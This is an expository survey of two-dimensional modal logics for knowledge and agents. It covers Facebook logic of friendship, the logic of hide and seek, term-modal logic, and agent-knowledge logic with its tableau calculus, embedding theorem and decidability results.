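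A weaker law, which allows more plans, requires only that n repetitions of K_a K_b imply n repetitions of K_b K_a, for some fixed n greater than 1. Under this law, planning remains decidable for two agents but becomes undecidable again for three or more.

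## Agents as a second dimension: logics of friendship and of hide and seek

In all the logics so far, agents appear only as subscripts. K_a and K_b are separate operators, and no formula can refer to the agents themselves or to relations between them. Suppose Ann wants to say that one of her friends knows p. If her only friends are Bob and Carol, we can write K_b p ∨ K_c p, but this formula leaves out friendship and stops expressing her claim once she makes a new friend. We could add an atom f_ab for "Ann and Bob are friends", with similar atoms for all other pairs, and write (f_ab ∧ K_b p) ∨ (f_ac ∧ K_c p) ∨ …, but then we need a finite list of everyone who might be her friend.

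Nishimura (2024), in *Agent-Knowledge Logic for Alternative Epistemic Logic*, gives "one of my friends knows p" as an example of a sentence that ordinary epistemic logic cannot express. This is right if a single formula must work for any number of agents. The word "my" also causes difficulty because its meaning depends on who is speaking. We can solve both problems by evaluating formulas at a pair of a world and an agent, which makes agents a second dimension. We then need names to pick out particular agents, and these come from hybrid logic.

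### Names in a modal language

Ordinary modal logic can express that p is true at some accessible world, but not at which one. Hybrid logic adds *nominals*, which are atoms true at exactly one world, and for each nominal n a *satisfaction operator* @_n:

- M, w ⊨ n exactly if n names w;
- M, w ⊨ @_n φ exactly if φ is true at the world that n names.

If the points are times and n is "it is five o'clock on 15 November 2021", then @_n *rain* means that it rains at that time. The formula @_n m means that n and m name the same point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* traces these ideas to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who in the 1960s translated statements about earlier and later instants into a logic of tenses by treating each instant as a proposition.

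Nominals also let us express new properties of the accessibility relation. For example, n → □¬n is valid in exactly those frames where no world leads to itself. No ordinary modal formula corresponds to this property. Suppose one frame has two worlds, each leading only to the other, and a second frame has one world that leads to itself. If an ordinary formula is false in the second frame under some valuation, we can copy that valuation to both worlds of the first frame, and the formula is false there too. So every ordinary formula valid in the first frame is also valid in the second. This argument fails for formulas with nominals, because a nominal can be true at only one world and so its valuation cannot be copied to both.

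This property matters for friendship, since nobody is their own friend.

### A grid of worlds and agents

Jeremy Seligman, Fenrong Liu and Patrick Girard introduced a logic of knowledge and friendship in 2011, often called "Facebook logic". In the version that Seligman, Liu and Girard (2013), in *Facebook and the epistemic logic of friendship*, present, each agent a has an S5 relation between worlds, and each world w has a friendship relation between agents. Friendship is symmetric and nobody is their own friend, but who is friends with whom may differ from world to world. An atom p stands for a property, as in "I am in danger". The operators K and F have no subscripts and mean "I know that" and "all my friends":

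- M, w, a ⊨ p exactly if a has the property p at w;
- M, w, a ⊨ n exactly if n names a;
- M, w, a ⊨ Kφ exactly if M, v, a ⊨ φ for every world v that a cannot tell from w;
- M, w, a ⊨ Fφ exactly if M, w, b ⊨ φ for every agent b who is a friend of a at w;
- M, w, a ⊨ @_n φ exactly if M, w, b ⊨ φ, where b is the agent that n names.

So K varies the world and keeps the agent fixed, while F and @_n vary the agent and keep the world fixed. We write ⟨F⟩φ for ¬F¬φ, which means "I have a friend who is φ". A nominal is now true at a whole column of the grid, since an agent has the same name in every world.

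Seligman and colleagues give an example about spies. Bella is friends with Charlie and Erik, who are not friends with each other. Erik is a spy and knows that the others are not. Bella knows that she and Charlie are not spies but is unsure about Erik. Charlie knows only that he is not a spy. The formula s means "I am a spy", and d, "I am in danger", abbreviates s ∨ ⟨F⟩s. Three worlds are enough to model this. Erik is the only spy in u0, nobody is a spy in u1, and Bella is the only spy in u2.

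```
            Charlie       Bella         Erik

u2:            d -------- s, d --------- d
               |                         |
u1:            · --------- · ----------- ·
               |           |
u0:            · --------- d --------- s, d
(actual)
```

The horizontal lines join friends, and the vertical lines join worlds that the agent at the top of the column cannot tell apart. A dot marks a pair where neither s nor d is true. We can now translate sentences about the three:

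| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kd | I know that I am in danger |
| ⟨F⟩Kd | I have a friend who knows that he or she is in danger |
| @_b Kd | Bella knows that she is in danger |
| K@_b d | I know that Bella is in danger |
| @_b ⟨F⟩e | Erik is a friend of Bella |
| @_b(K¬s ∧ ¬K⟨F⟩s) | Bella knows that she is not a spy but does not know that she has a friend who is |

The order of K and F matters. KFp means "I know that all my friends are p", and FKp means "each of my friends knows that he or she is p". Neither implies the other, as we can see at u0:

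| Agent | Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie | FK¬s: each of my friends knows that she is not a spy | true |
| Charlie | KF¬s: I know that none of my friends is a spy | false |
| Erik | KFd: I know that all my friends are in danger | true |
| Erik | FKd: each of my friends knows that she is in danger | false |

Bella is the only friend of both men. To evaluate KF¬s for Charlie, we first move along his links, which lead to u2, and then across to Bella, who is a spy there. For FK¬s, we first move across to Bella, and her links do not lead to u2. In a product frame every column would have the same vertical links, so the order would not matter.

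### Messages to one's friends

Before the police question all spies and their friends, everyone receives a message revealing whether he or she is in danger. To compute the effect, we delete an agent's link between two worlds if d is true of that agent in one and false in the other. Bella loses her only link, so she knows that she is in danger. Charlie no longer considers u2 possible, so he knows that he is safe.

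We can also describe the recipients by a formula and delete only their links. Suppose the message goes only to Bella's friends. Bella learns nothing about the spies, but she now knows that Charlie knows he is safe. She can work this out because everyone knows that the message was sent. For messages that outsiders do not notice, Seligman and colleagues use a construction based on the product update.

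A sender can also describe the content from different points of view. If Ann writes "You are in danger" to each of her friends, each learns something about themselves. If she writes "All my friends are in danger", a recipient who knows Ann's other friends also learns about them. Anyone can truthfully send "You are my friend" to all their friends, even without knowing who those friends are, because the system delivers the message only to them. The message can still be informative, since the recipients may not have known that the sender was their friend.

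Agents can also be uncertain about who is friends with whom. In another of their examples, Roger is cheating on his wife Mona, and Peggy knows. Roger expects Peggy to tell all her friends, but he does not know whether Mona is one of them. The model therefore needs worlds with different friendships. Peggy's message reaches Mona in only some of these worlds, so Roger does not know whether Mona will find out.

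Sentences like "all my friends know that they are friends with me" refer back to the speaker after FK⟨F⟩… has moved us to another agent. To express them, we need an additional operator, ↓n, which names the current agent n. The sentence then becomes ↓n FK⟨F⟩n. In a model with finitely many agents who all have names, we can replace ↓n with a disjunction that has one case for each agent. Seligman and colleagues point out that without this restriction, ↓ makes the logic undecidable, which one can prove with tilings.

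### Axioms for knowledge and friendship

In *Indexed Frames and Hybrid Logics*, Balbiani and Fernández González study the frames behind this logic in general. An *indexed frame* consists of a set of worlds, a set of agents, a relation between worlds for each agent, and a relation between agents for each world. It is a product frame if all agents have the same relation between worlds and all worlds have the same relation between agents.

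Without names, indexed frames have no laws that connect the two operators. Balbiani and Fernández González prove that their logic is the fusion K ⊗ K, and that it is likewise a fusion when the relations in each dimension obey T, K4, S4, S5 or S4.3. Their proof starts from the theorem of Kurucz and Zakharyaschev that the fusion of two such logics is the logic of all subframes of products. It then adds the points missing from a subframe. In the card game with a single pack, for example, we can add back the impossible deals 11, 22 and 33 as points that lead only to themselves. No link leads from the six original deals to these points, so every formula keeps its truth value at those six, and the result is an indexed frame.

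Names do create connections. Seligman and colleagues had left open whether the logic with names has a complete axiom system of the usual kind. Sano (2017), in *Axiomatizing Epistemic Logic of Friendship via Tree Sequent Calculus*, found one. It combines the axioms of K for knowledge, those of hybrid logic for friendship, and three axioms that link them:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| @_n m → K@_n m | if n and m are the same agent, I know it |
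| ¬@_n m → K¬@_n m | if they are different agents, I know it |
| @_n K@_n p ↔ @_n Kp | n knows that n is p exactly if n knows "I am p" |

These axioms are valid because each name refers to the same agent in every world and K never changes the current agent. They also idealise agents in two ways. Anyone who knows two user accounts knows whether they belong to the same person, and everyone knows their own name, since n → Kn is valid. The logic therefore cannot describe a man with amnesia who reads that n is in danger without realising that he is n. To include him, we would have to let K lead to pairs with a different agent.

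The axiom @_n⟨F⟩m → @_m⟨F⟩n makes friendship symmetric, and ¬@_n⟨F⟩n prevents people from being their own friends. Sano's completeness proof also covers these axioms and S4 or S5 for knowledge. Balbiani and Fernández González give a simpler proof, treat the exact class of models that Seligman and colleagues proposed, and add axioms for ↓. They also prove that the basic logic with names has the finite model property. A program can recognise finite models of this kind, so the logic is decidable.

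In a *hybrid product*, both dimensions have names and the frame is a full product. *Completeness of Tableau Calculi for Two-Dimensional Hybrid Logics* (Nishimura 2022) illustrates this with times and floors of a building. If i means "it is 12 o'clock" and a means "this is the tenth floor", then @_i @_a *meeting* describes a single point of the grid. @_i alone fixes the time but leaves the floor unchanged.

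Names make it easy to state how a product differs from an indexed frame. In a product, one moment leads to another on every floor or on none, so @_i ◇₁j → □₂@_i ◇₁j is valid for any two times i and j. The corresponding formula for friendship, @_n⟨F⟩m → K@_n⟨F⟩m, would mean that everyone knows who is friends with whom, but Roger is a counterexample. Sano had axiomatised hybrid products before turning to friendship. Nishimura added a proof procedure that searches for countermodels, but it does not always terminate, and it remained unknown whether the logic is decidable.

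### Two players on one board

In the logic of hide and seek, the agents are not points of a dimension. Instead, each of the two players has a dimension of his or her own. Li, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Subtle Nature of a Simple Logic of the Hide and Seek Game*, proposed this logic for a game in which a hider and a seeker move along the edges of one graph. A formula is true or false at a pair (x, y), where x is the hider's position and y the seeker's. The language has these elements:

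- atoms for the hider, whose truth depends only on x;
- atoms for the seeker, whose truth depends only on y;
- ◇_H and ◇_S, "the hider can move so that" and "the seeker can move so that", with □_H and □_S for "however the hider (or seeker) moves";
- a constant, which we write *same*, that is true exactly if x = y.

The formula □_H ◇_S *same* means that however the hider moves, the seeker can reach the same place in one move. Suppose the players may also stay where they are. On a triangle the formula is always true, because the seeker can reach every corner. On a square it is false if the players start at opposite corners, since the hider can stay put. The formula for a win within two rounds, □_H ◇_S(*same* ∨ □_H ◇_S *same*), is false there too, because wherever the seeker goes, the hider can move to the opposite corner or stay there. The hider can escape forever in this way, but each formula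 describes only a fixed number of rounds.

Such a formula is easy to check on a given board. Li, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) show in *A Simple Logic of the Hide and Seek Game* that this task, model checking, is P-complete, where P stands for polynomial time. Satisfiability is harder, because we have to find a suitable board.

### What the constant adds

Without *same*, the players hardly interact. Let α be a formula about the hider and β one about the seeker. A move by the hider cannot change β, so ◇_H(α ∧ β) is equivalent to ◇_H α ∧ β. Repeated use of this equivalence turns every formula into a Boolean combination of formulas that each concern a single player. To test whether α ∧ β is satisfiable, we look for a separate board for each formula and put the two side by side. Chen and Li (2023), in *Logic of the Hide and Seek Game*, give a complete axiom system for this language and prove that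 the logic is decidable and has the finite model property. The separation works because each atom concerns only one player. In an ordinary product, an atom may be true at any set of pairs, and K × K is nonelementary.

The constant lets us compare the places that two different routes lead to, which is enough to build a grid. The idea is easiest to see on a board with three kinds of edges, "right", "up" and "jump". Let both players start in the same place, from which at least one jump is possible. We require the following:

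1. If the hider jumps and then moves right or up, the seeker can reach the same place with a single jump. Jumps from the start therefore lead to every square the hider can reach in this way and then by any further moves right or up.
2. However the two players jump, if they land on the same square, the hider can move right from there and can also move up.
3. However the two players jump, if they land on the same square and the hider then goes right and up while the seeker goes up and right, they meet again.

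The formula □_H^jump □_H^right ◇_S^jump *same* expresses the first condition for a move to the right. The third condition closes each square of the grid, as the Church–Rosser property does in a product frame. The usual tiling argument, with the hider's atoms as tiles, then shows that satisfiability is undecidable.

The original proof of undecidability used several kinds of edges. Chen and Li showed that one kind is enough, so even the game on a plain graph has an undecidable logic. Some fragments of first-order logic are likewise decidable until one adds equality. An undecidable logic can still have a complete axiom system. *Reasoning under uncertainty in the game of Cops and Robbers* (2025) cites a manuscript by Dazhu Li and Katsuhiko Sano with a finite axiomatisation of hybrid products that contain such a constant.

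Agent-knowledge logic later combined the world–agent pairs of Facebook logic with atoms that depend on one coordinate only.

### Quantifying over agents

A more direct way to generalise about agents is to turn the subscript of K into a variable. Melvin Fitting, Lars Thalmann and Andrei Voronkov developed *term-modal logic* on this basis in 2001. "One of Ann's friends knows p" becomes ∃x(Friend(a, x) ∧ K_x p), which works for any number of friends. With D(x) for "x is in danger", we can also distinguish two sentences about Ann's knowledge:

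- K_a ∃x K_x D(x): Ann knows that somebody knows that he or she is in danger.
- ∃x K_a K_x D(x): there is somebody of whom Ann knows that he or she knows this.

Facebook logic can express the first sentence as @_a K⟨A⟩Kd if we add an operator ⟨A⟩ for "there is an agent who". To express the second, we have to choose an agent, move to Ann, and then return to the agent we chose. Unless we can list all the agents by name, we also need ↓ for this, and we write ⟨A⟩↓x @_a K@_x Kd.

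Anantha Padmanabha and R. Ramanujam showed that term-modal logic is undecidable even when its only atoms are propositional variables. This is because ¬K_x K_y ¬p, "x cannot rule out that y cannot rule out p", can act as a two-place predicate. If there are no conditions on the accessibility relations, we can construct a model in which this formula is true of exactly the pairs (x, y) we choose. Every first-order sentence with one two-place predicate can therefore be translated into term-modal logic, and no algorithm decides which of those first-order sentences are satisfiable.

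Padmanabha and Ramanujam also found a decidable fragment, in which the formula after K_x may contain no free variable except x. It includes ∃x K_x ∃y K_y p, "somebody knows that somebody knows p", but not ∃x∃y K_x K_y p, where we choose the second person before considering what the first one knows. Other restricted languages are decidable because they can be translated into parts of first-order logic already known to be decidable, such as formulas with two variables and two equivalence relations.

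Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern had proposed a more modest extension in 1993, which keeps a propositional language but drops the assumption that each agent has exactly one name. Agents may share a name or have several names. K_n then splits into two operators, "everyone called n knows" and "someone called n knows". A name may also be relative to the speaker, as "my friend" is, so "one of my friends knows p" needs no quantifier.

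## Agent-knowledge logic

In Facebook logic, the truth of an atom can vary with both the agent and the world. This suits "I am in danger". But the truth of "the coin shows heads" does not depend on who is speaking, and Facebook logic does not guarantee this. Agent-knowledge logic therefore takes its atoms from the logic of hide and seek, so that it can contain ordinary epistemic logic and also describe who is friends with whom. Nishimura presented it at a conference in 2024. The journal version, published in March 2026, replaces an outline of the main proof with a full proof that uses a different argument.

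### Four kinds of atoms

We evaluate formulas at pairs (x, y), where x is an agent and y is a world, or "epistemic alternative". The agent now comes first. There are four kinds of atoms:

| Kind | Written | Truth depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent atom | p_A | the agent | "I have a pollen allergy" |
| world atom | p_K | the world | "the Earth goes around the Sun" |
| agent name | a, b, c | the agent, true of exactly one | "I am Andy" |
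| world name | k, l | the world, true at exactly one | "this is world k" |

A model has a set of agents, a set of worlds, a relation R_y between agents for each world y, and a relation S_x between worlds for each agent x. Usually R_y represents friendship in y, and S_x is x's accessibility relation. A valuation V assigns a set of agents to each agent atom and a set of worlds to each world atom. It assigns a single agent or world to each name. The journal version requires the two sets to have no element in common. The truth clauses for ¬ and ∧ are the usual ones, and the others are:

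- M, (x, y) ⊨ p_A exactly if x is in V(p_A);
- M, (x, y) ⊨ p_K exactly if y is in V(p_K);
- M, (x, y) ⊨ a exactly if a names x;
- M, (x, y) ⊨ k exactly if k names y;
- M, (x, y) ⊨ □_A φ exactly if M, (x′, y) ⊨ φ for every agent x′ to whom R_y leads from x;
- M, (x, y) ⊨ □_K φ exactly if M, (x, y′) ⊨ φ for every world y′ to which S_x leads from y;
- M, (x, y) ⊨ @_a φ exactly if φ is true at (x′, y), where x′ is the agent that a names;
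- M, (x, y) ⊨ @_k φ exactly if φ is true at (x, y′), where y′ is the world that k names.

So □_A means "all my friends" and □_K means "I know that". As usual, ◇_A and ◇_K abbreviate ¬□_A¬ and ¬□_K¬. A formula @_a φ can still change its truth value from world to world, but @_a @_k φ has the same truth value at every pair. Some sentences about friends and knowledge are:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
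| □_A □_K p_K | all my friends know p |
| ◇_A □_K p_K | one of my friends knows p |
| □_K ◇_A □_K p_K | I know that one of my friends knows p |
| @_a □_K p_K | Andy knows p |

### Facts and personal properties

If Andy knows that the Earth goes around the Sun, then it does. The formula for this is @_a □_K p_K → p_K, and it is valid if every agent's accessibility relation is reflexive. To see why, suppose that @_a □_K p_K is true at (x, y), and let x′ be Andy.

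1. By the clause for @_a, □_K p_K is true at (x′, y).
2. Since Andy cannot rule out the world he is in, p_K is true at (x′, y).
3. The truth of p_K depends only on the world, so p_K is also true at (x, y).

In Facebook logic, the corresponding formula @_a Kp → p is not valid, because step 3 fails. Suppose there are two worlds that nobody can tell apart, and that Andy has a pollen allergy in both and Bob has one in neither. If a names Andy and p means "I have a pollen allergy", then @_a Kp is true for Bob, but p is false for him. This is the right result for allergies, since Andy can know that he has one when Bob does not.

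However, an agent has the same agent atoms in every world, so p_A → □_K p_A and @_a p_A → □_K @_a p_A are both valid. If "I have a pollen allergy" is an agent atom, everyone with the allergy knows they have it, and so does everyone else. So we cannot use an agent atom for "I am a spy" in the example where Bella is unsure about Erik. We could use a separate world atom for each person, such as "Erik is a spy", but then we would again need a list of all the people to say "one of my friends is a spy". Nishimura acknowledges that agent atoms and world names still lack practical applications.

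### Translating epistemic logic

World atoms and agent names are enough to translate ordinary epistemic logic. The translation T works as follows:

- T(p) = p_K, with a different world atom for each atom;
- T(¬φ) = ¬T(φ) and T(φ ∧ ψ) = T(φ) ∧ T(ψ);
- T(K_i φ) = @_i □_K T(φ), where we use i for both the subscript and the corresponding agent name.

For example, T(K_a(p ∧ K_b ¬q)) = @_a □_K(p_K ∧ @_b □_K ¬q_K). Katsuhiko Sano had suggested rewriting K_i φ this way in his 2011 Japanese review of the first paper on Facebook logic. The rewriting does not work in that logic because K_a p → p, which is valid for S5 knowledge, would become the invalid formula about Andy's allergy.

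We can use the coin to see how a translated formula works. Ann has looked under the cup and Bob has not:

```
              Ann       Bob

v: tails       ·         ·
                         |
u: heads       ·         ·
```

The line shows that Bob cannot tell the worlds apart, and every pair also has a loop. The formula K_b(K_a heads ∨ K_a ¬heads), "Bob knows that Ann knows whether it is heads", becomes

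@_b □_K(@_a □_K heads_K ∨ @_a □_K ¬heads_K).

Suppose we start at (Ann, u). The operator @_b takes us to (Bob, u), and for □_K we must check (Bob, u) and (Bob, v). From these, @_a leads to (Ann, u) and (Ann, v). Ann's links from each of these pairs lead only back to the same pair, so she knows *heads* at the first and ¬heads at the second. The formula is therefore true. The result is the same if we start from Bob, since @_b comes first.

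### The embedding theorem

The theorem states that φ is valid in epistemic logic exactly if T(φ) is valid in agent-knowledge logic. To prove each direction, we use a countermodel for one formula to build a countermodel for the other.

Suppose first that φ is false at world w of a Kripke model M. We build an agent-knowledge model with the agents and worlds of M. S_i is agent i's accessibility relation in M, each name i refers to agent i, and p_K is true at the worlds where p is true in M. We can leave friendship empty and choose the agent atoms and world names as we like, because translated formulas do not contain them. We now show by induction that, for every formula ψ, world v and agent j,

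ψ is true at v in M exactly if T(ψ) is true at (j, v) in the new model.

This holds for atoms by construction, and the steps for ¬ and ∧ are immediate. For K_i ψ, the translation @_i □_K T(ψ) is true at (j, v) exactly if T(ψ) is true at (i, v′) for every world v′ that S_i relates v to. By the induction hypothesis, this means ψ is true in M at every such v′. These are the worlds agent i cannot rule out at v, so this is the truth condition for K_i ψ. Hence T(φ) is false at (j, w) for every agent j.

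For the other direction, suppose T(φ) is false at some pair (x, y) of an agent-knowledge model. We build a Kripke model from its worlds. Agent i's accessibility relation is S_z, where z is the agent that i names, and p is true at the worlds where p_K is true. The same induction shows that, for any agent x′, T(ψ) is true at (x′, y′) if and only if ψ is true at y′. So φ is false at y.

Both constructions copy the accessibility relations unchanged, so if the relations are reflexive, serial, symmetric, transitive or Euclidean in one model, they have the same property in the other. The theorem therefore also holds for S4, S5 and KD45.

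### Proofs by tableau

A *tableau* is a systematic search for a countermodel. We assume that a formula is false and break it down until every possibility ends in a contradiction or we can read off a model. Every formula in Nishimura's tableaux has the form @_a @_k φ, which means that φ is true of agent a at world k. We first move all negations inwards until they apply only to atoms, using the equivalence of ¬@_a φ and @_a ¬φ.

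| Rule | Formulas on the branch | Formulas to add |
|---|---|---|
| ∧ | @_a @_k(φ ∧ ψ) | @_a @_k φ and @_a @_k ψ |
| ∨ | @_a @_k(φ ∨ ψ) | split the branch: @_a @_k φ on one side, @_a @_k ψ on the other |
| ◇_A | @_a @_k ◇_A φ | @_a @_k ◇_A b and @_b @_k φ, with a new name b |
| ◇_K | @_a @_k ◇_K φ | @_a @_k ◇_K l and @_a @_l φ, with a new name l |
| □_A | @_a @_k □_A φ and @_a @_k ◇_A b | @_b @_k φ |
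| □_K | @_a @_k □_K φ and @_a @_k ◇_K l | @_a @_l φ |
| @_A | @_a @_k @_b φ | @_b @_k φ |
| @_K | @_a @_k @_l φ | @_a @_l φ |
| Id_A | @_a @_k φ and @_a @_k b | @_b @_k φ |
| Id_K | @_a @_k φ and @_a @_k l | @_a @_l φ |
| ¬_A | @_a @_k ¬b | @_b @_k b |
| ¬_K | @_a @_k ¬l | @_a @_l l |

The ◇ rules introduce formulas such as @_a @_k ◇_A b, called *link formulas*, which record a link to a new agent or world. The second formula in a □ rule must be a link formula, and we never apply the ◇ or Id rules to link formulas. We also apply the ◇ and ¬ rules only once to each formula.

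A branch closes in either of two cases:

- It contains @_a @_k s and @_a @_l ¬s, where s is an agent atom or agent name. The worlds may differ because the truth of s depends only on the agent.
- It contains @_a @_k t and @_b @_k ¬t, where t is a world atom or world name. Here the agents may differ.

The conference version listed atoms and names separately and so had four cases. A formula is provable if we can close every branch of a tableau that starts from its negation.

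As an example, we prove ◇_A a ∧ @_a □_K p_K → ◇_A □_K p_K, which means "if Andy is my friend and knows p, then some friend of mine knows p". Let m name me and k name the present world.

| Line | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | @_m @_k(◇_A a ∧ @_a □_K p_K ∧ □_A ◇_K ¬p_K) | negation of the formula |
| 2 | @_m @_k ◇_A a | ∧, from 1 |
| 3 | @_m @_k @_a □_K p_K | ∧, from 1 |
| 4 | @_m @_k □_A ◇_K ¬p_K | ∧, from 1 |
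| 5 | @_m @_k ◇_A c | ◇_A, from 2 |
| 6 | @_c @_k a | ◇_A, from 2 |
| 7 | @_a @_k □_K p_K | @_A, from 3 |
| 8 | @_c @_k ◇_K ¬p_K | □_A, from 4 and 5 |
| 9 | @_a @_k ◇_K ¬p_K | Id_A, from 8 and 6 |
| 10 | @_a @_k ◇_K l | ◇_K, from 9 |
| 11 | @_a @_l ¬p_K | ◇_K, from 9 |
| 12 | @_a @_l p_K | □_K, from 7 and 10 |

Line 2 is not a link formula, though it looks like one, because no ◇ rule introduced it. We therefore first call the friend c, and line 6 identifies c as Andy. Line 4 means that none of my friends knows p, so Andy cannot rule out a world l where p is false. But he knows p, so p is also true at l. Lines 11 and 12 thus contradict each other, and the only branch closes.

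### Why the search ends

In Nishimura's earlier tableaux for hybrid products, the search for a model of ◇_A p ∧ □_A ◇_K q ∧ □_K ◇_A r never ends. This formula means that I have a friend who is p, that none of my friends can rule out q, and that I know I have a friend who is r.

1. I need a friend c₁, and c₁ needs a world l₁ where q is true.
2. In a product, everyone has the same links between worlds, so I cannot rule out l₁ either. I therefore need a friend c₂ there.
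3. In a product, friendship is the same in every world, so c₂ is also my friend in the present world. She then needs a new world l₂, and so on.

In agent-knowledge logic, the link to l₁ belongs to c₁ and does not affect what I can rule out, so step 2 does not occur and the search ends after c₁ and l₁.

To prove that every search ends, Nishimura assigns each pair of names on a branch, such as (a, k), the length of the longest formula that the branch contains for it. This length decreases whenever a ◇ rule generates one pair from another. It cannot decrease forever, so every chain of pairs in which each generates the next is finite.

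The conference outline concluded from this that branches are finite. But some pairs do not come from a ◇ rule. If l is a new world and the formula contains @_b, we can jump to the pair (b, l), and in principle this could happen for infinitely many new worlds. The journal version attaches each such pair to an earlier pair from which an @, Id or ¬ rule leads to it, and whose longest formula is at least as long. All the pairs then form one tree in which each pair has finitely many successors, so an infinite branch of the tableau would give this tree an infinite path. Each jump leads to a name from the original formula, so only finitely many different pairs can follow one another by jumps alone. The path would therefore contain infinitely many ◇ steps, and the length of the longest formula would decrease forever, which is impossible.

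If a branch stays open after we have applied all the rules, its names provide the agents and worlds of a countermodel, and its link formulas provide the relations. Since the branch is finite, so is the model. Nishimura concludes that the calculus proves every valid formula, that the logic has the finite model property, and that it is decidable.

### A missing case, and a direct proof

As printed, the calculus misses some valid formulas. One of them is (@_k b ∧ p_A) → @_b p_A: if I am Bob at world k and I have a pollen allergy, then Bob has a pollen allergy. Let m be a name for me and n a name for the present world. After we have applied the ∧ and @ rules, the branch contains

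@_m @_k b, @_m @_n p_A and @_b @_n ¬p_A.

To close the branch, we would have to move p_A from m to b. The rule Id_A would allow this if the branch contained @_m @_n b, but it contains @_m @_k b, which has the world k instead of n. Applying the rules repeatedly yields only @_b @_k b, and the branch stays open.

Agents have the same name in every world, so we can safely let the two formulas in Id_A mention different worlds. With this change, the branch closes. Nishimura's earlier calculus did not have this problem, because its rules shorten @_m @_k b to @_m b before using it.

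The logic is decidable in any case, since we can prove the finite model property without tableaux. Suppose that φ is true at some pair of a possibly infinite model. We again move all negations inwards.

1. Start with this pair.
2. For each pair chosen so far and each part of φ that begins with ◇ and is true there, choose one linked pair that makes it true, and mark the link.
3. For each @ in φ, add the pair to which it leads.
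4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as many times as φ has nested operators.
5. Keep only the agents and worlds that occur in the chosen pairs or have names in φ, and only the marked links.

In the smaller model φ is still true at the first pair. Each ◇ formula that we need has its chosen witness. The □ formulas stay true because we have only removed links, and atoms keep their truth values because they depend on a single agent or world. (If we kept all the old links between the remaining agents and worlds, a □ formula could lead to pairs for which we had chosen no witnesses.)

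For a formula of length n, each pair requires at most n others in each of at most n rounds, which gives a bound of roughly nⁿ pairs. An algorithm can therefore search all models up to a fixed size.

### In what sense it is a product

Nishimura describes the logic as a product of knowledge structures and relationships among agents. The set of world-agent pairs is a product, but the frame is only an indexed frame, as in Facebook logic, because friendship can differ between worlds and knowledge can differ between agents.

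One agent and two worlds are enough to violate all three laws of product frames. Here we use another of Nishimura's readings of R_y, that one agent can see another's posts on the social network X. Ann does not know whether X has blocked her account. She can see her own posts in world v, where her account is not blocked, but nobody's posts in world u, where it is. So R_v links Ann to herself, R_u is empty, and S_Ann links both worlds to themselves and each other. Let *blocked* be a world atom true only at u.

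| Law | Fails at | φ | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇_K ◇_A φ → ◇_A ◇_K φ | (Ann, u) | ¬blocked | we can go to v and follow Ann's link to herself there, but u has no link between agents |
| ◇_A ◇_K φ → ◇_K ◇_A φ | (Ann, v) | blocked | we can follow Ann's link to herself at v and then go to u, but in the other order we can only end at v |
| ◇_A □_K φ → □_K ◇_A φ | (Ann, v) | any tautology | the left side is true, but u has no link between agents |

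We could exclude this model by requiring agents to know who their friends are. Balbiani and Fernández González give an axiom for this, which becomes ◇_A b → □_K ◇_A b in our notation. But commutativity would still fail, because agents differ in what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob are friends in both worlds of the coin example. At (Bob, u), ◇_K ◇_A ¬heads_K is true, since Bob cannot rule out v, where Ann is his friend and the coin shows tails. But ◇_A ◇_K ¬heads_K is false, because Ann is his only friend and she has ruled out v.

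If the frame were a product, all agents would have the same accessibility relation. For translated formulas, @_a □_K φ and @_b □_K φ would then be equivalent, so Ann and Bob would know the same facts. A logic of several agents' knowledge must therefore let the accessibility relation vary between agents, and this variation breaks commutativity.

It also explains why the tiling proofs of undecidability do not apply. Those proofs need links from x to x′ and from y to y′ to complete a square, as they always do in a product. In an agent-knowledge model, x and x′ may be friends at y but not at y′, and at y, x may be unable to rule out y′ while x′ can. The pair (x′, y′) still exists, but the conditions on neighbouring tiles then do not constrain it.

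We can use names to complete particular squares, for example by requiring both @_a @_k ◇_A b and @_a @_l ◇_A b. But a formula contains only finitely many names, and an infinite grid has infinitely many squares. Agent-knowledge logic also lacks the constant *same*, which completes the squares in the logic of hide and seek.

### What the journal version leaves open

**Conditions on the relations.** The completeness and decidability theorems concern models with no conditions on the relations, so the calculus cannot prove "if Andy knows p, then p". To make knowledge reflexive, we could add a rule that leads from @_a @_k □_K φ to @_a @_k φ. Our direct proof of decidability also covers this case, since we can add loops to the smaller model without making φ false. For full S5 knowledge, the proof would need a more careful choice of witnesses, but the translated formulas are still decidable by the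 embedding theorem.

**Knowledge of groups.** The journal version adds a clause for E_G φ, which is true at a pair if @_a □_K φ is true there for every name a in the group G. For a finite group, E_G φ is equivalent to the conjunction of these formulas. Nishimura leaves common and distributed knowledge to future work and suggests the muddy children puzzle as a test case. Distributed knowledge is harder to interpret when φ depends on the agent. If Ann and Bob's pooled information establishes "one of my friends knows p", we have to decide whose friends "my" refers to. Translated formulas avoid this problem because their truth depends only on the world.

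**Everyone and someone.** The language cannot express "somebody knows p", because □_A and ◇_A quantify only over friends. As in Facebook logic, we can add ⟨A⟩ for "there is an agent who" and [A] for "all agents". Then □_K [A] □_K p_K means "I know that everyone knows p", and ⟨A⟩ □_A □_K p_K means "there is somebody all of whose friends know p". Nishimura proposes these operators but does not determine whether the logic stays decidable with them. Our direct proof no longer works, because [A]φ also quantifies over the agents we add later as witnesses.

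Neither version gives an axiom system. Existing systems for the logics of friendship and of hide and seek provide a starting point. A system for agent-knowledge logic would also have to prove p_K ↔ @_a p_K and p_A ↔ @_k p_A, which hold because the truth of each atom depends on only one coordinate.

**Complexity.** The conference version stated that satisfiability "must" be PSPACE-complete if the logic is to serve as an alternative to epistemic logic. The journal version presents this only as an expectation and notes that the fusion K ⊗ K is PSPACE-complete. This does not settle the question, because names and one-coordinate atoms connect pairs that are unrelated in a fusion. The embedding theorem shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and the bound of about nⁿ pairs in our direct proof places it in NEXPTIME.
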